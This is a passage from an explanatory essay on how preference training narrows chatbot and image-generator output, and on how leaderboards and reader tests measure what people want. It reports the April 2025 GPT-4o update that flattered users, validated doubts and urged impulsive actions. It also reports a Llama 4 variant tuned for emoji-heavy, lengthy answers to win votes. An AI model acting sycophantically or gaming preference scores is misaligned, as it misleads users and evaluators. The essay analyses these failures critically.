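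Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, which makes each answer's probability proportional to e^reward. A 60/40 split then stays at 60/40 whatever the starting odds. In its pure form, the method produced unnatural text, probably because meaningless answers vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the reward model still gives them some score. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but it also more than doubled the length of Llama's answers.

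A chatbot that matches its reward model may still not match the preferences of the people whose judgments trained that model. In a 2025 paper on social choice, Xiao and colleagues propose that a chatbot's mixture of answers should also be fair to subgroups with different preferences, and prove that RLHF doesn't meet this requirement.

### Typicality bias

Raters may also add to the starting model's lopsidedness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar, predictable text, partly because it is easy to take in. They call this "typicality bias". They treat an answer as more typical the more probable it is under a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

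In their account, the reward for an answer is

true usefulness + α × ln(starting probability),

where α is the strength of the bias. They also include a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and so has no effect on the comparison. Putting this reward into the solution for RLHF gives

new probability is proportional to (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness/β).

If several answers are equally useful, only the first part matters. Suppose a model can tell four equally good jokes about coffee, and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 64, 27, 8 and 1, which add up to 100, so after optimization the model tells the jokes 64%, 27%, 8% and 1% of the time. The raters' slight preference for familiar answers has nearly eliminated the rarest joke.

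To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which both answers were rated equally correct, and checked whether people rated the more typical answer as more helpful. People did tend to favor the more typical answer, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

These figures are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so part of the effect could be real usefulness. The estimate also uses the log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If we put α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly into the formula, the exponent is 6.7. If the per-token figure is an average over a joke of 20 tokens, the exponent is about 1.3.

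### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose fixing this by asking the chatbot for five answers together with their probabilities, which they call "verbalized sampling". A chatbot that favors typical answers will tend to repeat the same joke about coffee when asked for one, but a typical list of five contains five different jokes.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, and compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. They measured variety with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), so higher scores mean more variety.

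| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of it for jokes. Human judges, who rated the variety of pairs from 1 to 4, gave jokes a similar pattern of ratings, averaging 1.83 without a list, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with probabilities added. For stories, a plain list barely raised the average (from 2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. According to the AI model that judged quality, the basic version of the method lowered it somewhat, especially with smaller models.

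An outside test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the same request with probabilities covered 87%. With a small Llama model, the plain request covered 92% and the request with probabilities covered 94%.

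Both kinds of list show that a chatbot can still produce much of the variety it doesn't offer by default. But a list would help no matter what suppressed that variety, so the results don't show that typicality bias was the cause.

### Measuring sameness

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements of how similar models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as those for stories or ideas. For 100 of these, they sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

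Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the similarity of about 0.8 with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but questioned what it means. Jiang and colleagues had compared it only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically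 had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So there is some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

Counting ideas directly is more informative. A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors about time and 90.2% of the older models', while weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%, respectively. One idea dominated, and many others were rare. The river's dominance may reflect ordinary human usage, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Across twelve topics, rewording the request, for example by asking for the work of a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly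 rise.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied the missing human comparison. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 requests in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers.

| Whose answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

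The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because a person asked the same question 50 times would remember it. By that comparison, models are more alike than people in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between the first and last rows. Davey and colleagues didn't report the same check for different models. Shared habits of tone and layout may also explain part of the difference.

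Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Some decline is inevitable for answers of similar quality, for the same reason that Hönekopp found less agreement about middling faces. But even small errors matter, because at β = 0.1, a mistaken reward gap of 0.4 has the same effect as a real 60/40 preference.

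### Where the sameness comes from

The formula shows that preference training can narrow a chatbot's answers, but not how much of the narrowing it causes in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by one 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at each stage of its development. The base model scored 45.4. The score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. So about 70% of the loss came before the model had learned from any comparisons, although DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety.

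Other research points to training on preferences as the main cause of reduced variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test produced answers that all meant the same thing.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It compares versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of training. All the versions share one base model, so the differences between them can't come from the data used to build the base. The table gives the average change in variety across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

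| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned to imitate the reasoning of only two other models and lost most of its variety immediately, which left DPO little to remove. Instruct learned from broader examples and lost more of its variety during DPO. The two aren't fully comparable, because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety. Some of Instruct's preference data also came from a GPT model's judgments, so these figures don't isolate the effect of human taste.

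Less variety can also mean better answers. When the base model wrote 16 stories from one prompt, about 6.9 were distinct by one measure, compared with about 2.6 for the trained models, Think and Instruct. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety was mistakes. But on one test of following instructions, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers.

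Training can narrow a model's output even without human preferences, as in reinforcement learning where a program marks each solution right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains how one correct method can still crowd out the others. Suppose a model uses two correct methods equally often, and a batch of eight attempts happens to contain five of one and three of the other. Training reinforces what appears in the batch, so the first method becomes slightly more common, is likely to appear more often in the next batch, and gains again. Once a method rarely appears in batches, training has little chance to restore it.

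*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports another case in which taste should hardly matter. On prompts where every option should have been equally likely, models chose the same one more than 94% of the time. The paper attributes this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

The resemblance between different companies' models needs a further explanation. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' output, but leave the question open. Some developers do train on other models' output. Olmo 3 Think was trained on output from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 Instruct on output from several GPT models. Training on another model's answers may also pass on the preferences of the people who rated that model. Researchers could measure the effect of pooled taste itself by fine-tuning several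 copies of one model on the same examples, then training each copy on comparisons from a different group of raters.

### Small rewards that add up

A reward model can also favour features that raters like only slightly, such as greater length, a bulleted list or a compliment to the user. Suppose each of six such features alone raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 55%, and so adds about 0.2 to the reward. If the starting model includes each feature half the time, independently, one answer in 64 has all six.

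At β = 0.1, the odds of including each feature rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so each appears in 88% of answers, and nearly half of answers have all six. Raters may never have wanted this combination. They may welcome a long answer or a compliment, but a long answer that opens with a compliment, lists the obvious and closes with an offer of more help can be tiresome.

*America's Most Wanted* combines popular items in much the same way. Unlike the people in the telephone poll, a chatbot's raters can reject an answer that combines too many features, but only about 3% of the pairs they see would include an answer with all six. With so few examples, a reward model may simply add up the features' separate effects. If the developer collects new ratings once the chatbot regularly gives overloaded answers, those ratings could correct the mistake.

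Length, lists and compliments fit almost any subject, so answers that use them are more likely to be formulaic than incoherent. A feature doesn't have to be popular with everyone for the chatbot to adopt it. If 55% of raters like longer answers and 45% like shorter ones, the chatbot will write long answers most of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to detect such rewards. Researchers take an answer and exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. They compare how often the reward model and human judges prefer the altered version. If the model prefers the altered version more often than people do, the model is overvaluing the feature. The paper proposes correcting this by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer is marked as worse.

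### Pictures and the "AI look"

Image generators often work from detailed descriptions written by a chatbot, so repetitive descriptions can lead to repetitive images. Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot for captions for images of an astronaut on a horse. Requests for one caption at a time kept leading to photorealistic scenes, typically in a desert. Verbalized sampling also led to a storybook watercolour and a baroque oil painting, so the image generator could produce other styles when the caption called for them.

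Developers also use aesthetic-score predictors, models trained on people's ratings of pictures to estimate how attractive a new picture is. They can use the scores to select training images or as a reward during training. Either way, a slight average preference for soft light or a blurred background can become standard in the model's pictures. People often call the glossy, waxy result the "AI look".

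Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, argued against pooled taste when it released its own model in 2025. Krea thinks many people's ratings help with matters that have a right answer, such as anatomy or legible lettering, but that mixing different tastes makes pictures look worse. So it chose a style and collected preferences to suit it. This is Krea's opinion, and it had a commercial reason to present its competitors' pictures as bland. The argument is plausible where tastes are divided, but a company that replaces pooled taste with its own still needs to find out how many people share it.

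## Testing whether anyone wants the result

A company learns whether people want its product only when they try the finished version, whether it followed pooled taste or, like Krea, its own. Many tests instead measure how a product does on average in a quick comparison with a rival, which is easier to find out. A product can win that comparison even if few people would choose it for themselves.

### A test procedure

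A useful test starts with choosing what to compare the result against. In the comparison that McKean suggested, someone who dislikes Picasso, Rembrandt and Matisse might pick *America's Most Wanted* without much wanting it. A stricter test compares the result with each person's own favourite, which could be the painting they would most like to hang or the version of a chatbot they already use.

Testers should hide who made each work, which is hard when people know their favourite well. They could ask each person to name a favourite painter some weeks before the test, then pair the optimized picture with a less familiar one by that painter. They should also vary the order in which the two are shown and let people take neither.

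After the first choice, participants live with the product for a month and choose again, in case they come to like it less, as the students did with Kinkade's cottage paintings. Some participants should spend the month with the rival product instead, because people tire of most things and a falling rating may reflect only that. Repeated answers also help to separate lasting preferences from careless responses, as they did in Hönekopp's study of faces.

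The results should include more than the mean. Suppose everyone gives their own favourite 8 out of 10 and refuses anything below 4.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Everyone gives 6 | Half give 10, half give 2 |
| Mean rating | 6 | 6 |
| Share who prefer it to the other product | 50% | 50% |
| Share who rank it above their own favourite | 0% | 50% |
| Share who would refuse it | 0% | 50% |

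A and B have the same mean rating and would tie in a head-to-head vote, but A would replace nobody's favourite, while B would delight half of the people and repel the rest. If the two halves differ in a trait that testers recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, the report should give each group's figures. Groups that testers pick after seeing the ratings, as with Moskowitz's perfume groups, are less reliable.

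No sample can prove that nobody wants something. If none of 100 randomly chosen people prefers a painting to their own favourite, the true share could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or 7.5 million people in a country with 250 million adults. If the same were true of a sample of 1,001, the size of Komar and Melamid's American poll, the limit would fall to about 0.3%, or 750,000 people.

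### Blind tests of AI writing

Chatbots learn partly from pooled ratings, so if pooling reliably produced unwanted things, readers should reject what chatbots write. In several blind tests, readers have instead preferred it to human writing. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 article by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. According to the article's title, AI poems were indistinguishable from human ones and people rated them more favourably. Chatbots were much weaker then than they are now.

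*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most detailed study of prose. Three chatbots and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgments. The chatbots worked from instructions and examples in one condition, and in the other the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was to imitate.

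| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted chatbots | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Writing quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Likeness to the author's style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Likeness to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and those for the prompted chatbots follow from its odds ratios. The odds ratio of 5.42 for general readers' judgments of quality means they chose the AI passage 70% of the time, not that they preferred it by more than five to one. This is because the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds.

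The prompted chatbots are the better test of pooled taste. General readers preferred the chatbots' writing in a small majority of judgments, while trained writers rejected it nearly three times in four. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave, in what seems to be the same experiment with an earlier set of 131 general readers. General readers often praised a passage for its flow or because it was easier to follow. Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery. This fits the theory of processing fluency.

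Fine-tuning on one author is close to the opposite of pooling, since it pulls the chatbot away from its usual style towards one person's. It also made the chatbot's writing less clichéd. Trained writers then chose the AI passage 58% of the time, which suggests that the chatbot's usual style had been putting them off. But the human passages were imitations too, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred the AI's imitation of Han Kang to Han Kang's own writing.

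General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on the quality of the prompted chatbots' passages, while the trained writers scored 0.41. We can therefore infer very little from a 57% majority about which passage a particular reader would like. *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* is more helpful because it also reports how individual raters split. ChatGPT's titles for medical papers won 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons with the published ones, and 16 of the 21 raters preferred the AI titles overall, while five preferred the human ones.

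### Longer reading

A 450-word passage takes two or three minutes to read. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 avid readers longer passages. Each person read the openings of two recent novels, about 8,000 words apiece, in both the published English translation and an AI translation. Two people read each book, one starting with the published version and the other with the AI version. After a day's break, they compared the versions again in pieces of about 300 words.

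After longer readings, readers would rather have continued with the human translation in 19 of 30 cases (63%). In short comparisons, they preferred it in 522 of 772 (68%). Only the second result was statistically significant, but the shares are similar, so the difference in significance comes mostly from the number of comparisons. Readers were often willing to continue with the AI versions too. They rated their willingness to go on 4 or 5 out of 5 after 54% of the AI readings, compared with 66% of the human ones.

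The AI translations were compared with a professional translation that a publisher had already chosen to sell, which makes this a harder test than most. It is weaker evidence about invention, since a novelist had already supplied the story. Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including AI judges, favoured the AI translations, so a publisher who relied on those measures would have misjudged these readers.

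Readers correctly guessed which version was AI in only 17 of 30 cases, and they tended to prefer the one they believed to be human. They may have been biased against AI, or assumed that the version they liked better was the human one. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested the effect of labels by telling readers of short fiction that a person had written it, that an AI had, or nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But with about 250 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of 0.4, so it's still sensible to hide the labels.

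Evidence of lasting demand comes from what people do outside tests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Some users clearly wanted something from it, since they asked for variations on the same story over long periods. But heavy users produced much of this fiction, so a third of conversations doesn't mean a third of users. Each user was also steering a story to their own taste, so their persistence is poor evidence of demand for a single story written for everyone.

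### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot companies test on a far larger scale than any of these researchers, and one of their best-known failures involved approval ratings. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

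The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, much as each of the roommates' purchases had. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

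OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the model's sycophancy. Results on its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

Thumbs-up ratings may have failed here because users rate one answer at a time. Suppose a chatbot praises every business plan it sees. Each user may enjoy the praise and click the thumb, but none of them can learn from it whether their plan is any good, because every plan gets praised. A vote on one answer doesn't capture that pattern. Training on such votes can then turn a slight preference for agreement into near-constant agreement.

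The case is good evidence that users' approval can rise while a product gets worse by its maker's standards, but much weaker evidence that users didn't want the product. OpenAI published no figures on how many people disliked the update. It said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 50,000 complaints would have come from only one user in 10,000. Many others may have enjoyed the flattery. The objection was also partly about safety, and people can want something that harms them.

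OpenAI said it would give hands-on testing more weight and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when its metrics were good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase, but the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, whose reactions may not match those of ordinary users.

### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a public leaderboard where anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

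Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that in spring 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that Meta's public release lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena's organizers published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) observed that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They changed their policies and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

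The drop from second to 32nd compares two different models, so it doesn't show that voters changed their minds about either. Voters did choose the experimental model's answers, but the leaderboard didn't test whether they would still choose them after a month of reading its emojis. The clearest fault was poor disclosure, which led people to mistake one product's score for another's.

The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became suspicious of the ranking when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but disappointed him when he used it, while Claude 3.5, one of his favourites, ranked much lower. One expert's preferences can differ from the majority's without either being wrong.

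*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could keep their weaker results secret. Choosing the best of many scores selects partly for luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models and so has an interest in the rules.

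Arena, the organizer, also has an interest. It replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, that any company could test variants privately, and that luck added only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a gain that would fade as new votes came in. Both sides are right about the identical copies, because chance alone was enough to move a model four places. If 27 identical variants each had a margin of about 20 points either way, the highest-scoring one would score about 20 points too high on average. Those extra points help in a tight ranking, but they raise the expected share of wins against an equal rival only from 50% to 53%.

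Differences between variants that aren't identical matter more here. Two versions of another Cohere model, for example, scored 1059 and 1097. Arena argues that any non-trivial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. But the leaderboard measures how much its voters like a model, so private testing is another way to optimize for a pooled score. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on leaderboard data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that the test used only 500 prompts and an AI judge.

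### How leaderboards correct for style

The usual correction for style, described by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length, the term is a fitted weight multiplied by

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Chatbot Arena's style correction measures the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length, because readers will hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer. The fraction is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The correction includes similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. A model's corrected score estimates how it would do against answers of the same length and format. When the organizers first applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Claude 3.5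 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for emojis and tone to the ranking, and the experimental Llama 4 dropped. Length had more than five times the weight of any other feature. The weight for emojis was close to zero, so emojis may not have won Llama many votes, but very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

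These corrections rest on observed votes rather than experiments. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length may remove some real quality from the score. The corrections also miss the effects of anything nobody measures. For instance, the AI that labels tone has instructions to ignore the user's messages, so it can't detect when a cheerful answer agrees with a foolish plan and would have missed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

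Voters also miss factual errors. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%. AI agents check the claims by searching the web. Answers on Arena's main text leaderboard contained about five checkable claims each, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. Users have to switch this ranking on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

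Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records smaller fixes. Since September 2025, a model that its maker tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until enough people have voted on it after release, and a filter removes voters with statistically abnormal patterns. In May 2026 the organizers also began correcting for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left when a comparison interrupts an ordinary chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

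None of these corrections makes the vote a test of lasting value. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that around 70% of votes were the first in a session, so most came before the voter had compared many answers that day. A single score also can't distinguish a model that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the voters love and the other half can't stand, just as the head-to-head vote between products A and B couldn't. Because the score is relative, it doesn't show how many people would rather have had neither answer, even though voters can mark both as bad.

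Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two rankings added in 2026. One uses reward models trained on millions of past votes, so it will probably repeat the voters' blind spots. The other, for AI agents, includes signs of what people do with the results, such as whether they download a file or have to ask again. A download is better evidence that someone wants a result than a vote between two anonymous models' answers, although some people will never open the files they download.

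## Choosing between one output, several outputs and an author's judgement

Suppose half the people in a test love a product and the other half refuse it. A tea company can sell a second tea, but a town with one suitable wall can't paint two murals on it, and a parliament can't give each voter a different law. A rule about what a chatbot refuses also has to apply to nearly everyone, because instructions for making a poison can harm people who never use the chatbot. However, the chatbot can give short answers to a user who prefers them without affecting other users.

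Sometimes people can share by taking turns. The town could repaint its wall every five years and let a different group choose each time.

| How people differ | If everyone must share one thing | If it can vary |
|---|---|---|
| They make random mistakes about a question with a right answer | Combine many independent judgements | Give everyone the same answer |
| They want different amounts but accept a compromise | Choose a middle amount | Let each person adjust it |
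| They form groups that refuse each other's favourite | Protect the worst-off group, draw lots or negotiate | Make a version for each group |
| They can't say what they want until they see it | Commission several complete drafts and test them | Let several authors follow their own judgement |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows how much a second version can help. Three groups of equal size score summaries of different lengths.

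| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group with a slight preference for medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

If everyone must get the same summary, the short and long ones tie for the best average. But the medium one wins the most comparisons, because two of the three groups prefer it in each comparison, so ordinary preference training favours it. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". If each group can have its own favourite, the average rises to 3.

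### Personal reward models

A developer could give every user a personal reward model, but nobody rates enough answers to train one from scratch. Researchers therefore build personal models out of shared parts. A user's reward for an answer is

w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …,

where each φ is the answer's score on a reward function that all users share, and each w is the weight that this user puts on it. Suppose one function scores brevity and another scores detail. A short summary gets 4 and 1, and a long one gets 1 and 4. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, her rewards are 3.7 for the short summary and 1.3 for the long one. Ben, with the opposite weights, has the opposite rewards. In practice, training finds the functions, and they may not correspond to anything as easy to name as brevity.

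The system then has to estimate only a few weights for each user. Even that is difficult with PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, because the average participant had fewer than six conversations. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible tastes for each user, which narrows as the user makes more choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for starting weights that a single small adjustment can fit to a new user. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred.

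| | Users | One pooled model | Personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | Real | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | Real | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real | 68.1% | 69.3% |

Personalization helps a lot with simulated users, whose tastes the researchers made consistent and different from one another, but very little with real users. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM, but that personalized model started from a newer pretrained model than the pooled one did, so 64.9% is the fairer figure to compare.

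Real people's tastes may vary less from person to person than the simulated ones, or a handful of ratings may be too few to reveal the differences. Inconsistent choices also limit what any model can predict. If people pick the answer they like less 20% of the time, even a perfect model of their tastes will be right only 80% of the time.

Cai and colleagues report that their model was only about 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. Luck could produce a figure this low even if the model were no worse at predicting people with unusual tastes. A typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, and the researchers set aside half of each user's data for testing. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting any user's choice correctly, and each user had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%.

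### Groups and mixtures

A group supplies more data than one person. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a common way of finding groups. The procedure starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices, and refits each model to its own users. It repeats the assignment and refitting until the groups stop changing. As with Moskowitz's perfume panel, the procedure will produce groups whether or not people fall into distinct camps.

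Another approach, a mixture model, can be fitted without records of who made each choice. It assumes that several groups exist and estimates their sizes and reward models together. If 60% of raters belong to a group that picks answer a 90% of the time, and the rest pick it 20% of the time, the mixture predicts that a will win 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights of its reward models depend on the request, since people who disagree about poems may agree about recipes. It then adjusts the weights using a smaller set of choices with added context, such as a user's instructions. In the simplest version of the rule, each model's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the user's choice, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If two models start with equal weights, and one gave the user's choice a probability of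 80% while the other gave it 20%, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, it would take seven such choices in a row to shift the weights that far. So a few choices can identify a user with very distinctive taste, but not one whose taste is only slightly unusual.

Anonymous comparisons may not reveal the groups. Suppose half of the raters rank summaries short, medium, long, and the other half rank them long, medium, short. The raters then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked them medium, long, short and the other half ranked them short, long, medium. Medium is nobody's favourite in the first population, but it is the favourite of half the raters in the second.

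In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt a theorem that shows how general this problem is. Under their standard model of rankings, a developer cannot be sure of recovering k groups unless each rater ranks at least 2k answers, so two groups require four. In their simulations of three or four groups, a mixture model fitted to pairwise comparisons sorted raters no better than guessing. Their remedy is to lengthen each ranking with machine-written answers, which they assume are worse than the ones people ranked. A developer can also record which comparisons came from the same person. In the example with summaries, anyone who compares the medium summary with both of the others reveals which population they belong to.

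### Sets of reward models that match the raters' split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small set of reward models that together reproduce how often people disagree, without trying to recover the real groups. If 60% of raters prefer a to b, then models with 60% of the total weight should score a higher, and the shares should match for every other pair too. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares. For this pair, five equally weighted models have no error if three of them score a higher. A single model that always scores the majority's choice higher has an error of 0.4², or 0.16.

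The first model is trained on the share of raters who preferred each answer, the second on the errors that the first leaves, and so on, with the weights adjusted each time. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model that always picks a winner could have, and the improvement levelled off at about six models. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60/40 split, so the advantage matters mainly when a developer heavily optimizes a chatbot for the scores. Optimizing for one reward model then leads to nearly the same answer every time, but a developer with several can train a separate chatbot on each.

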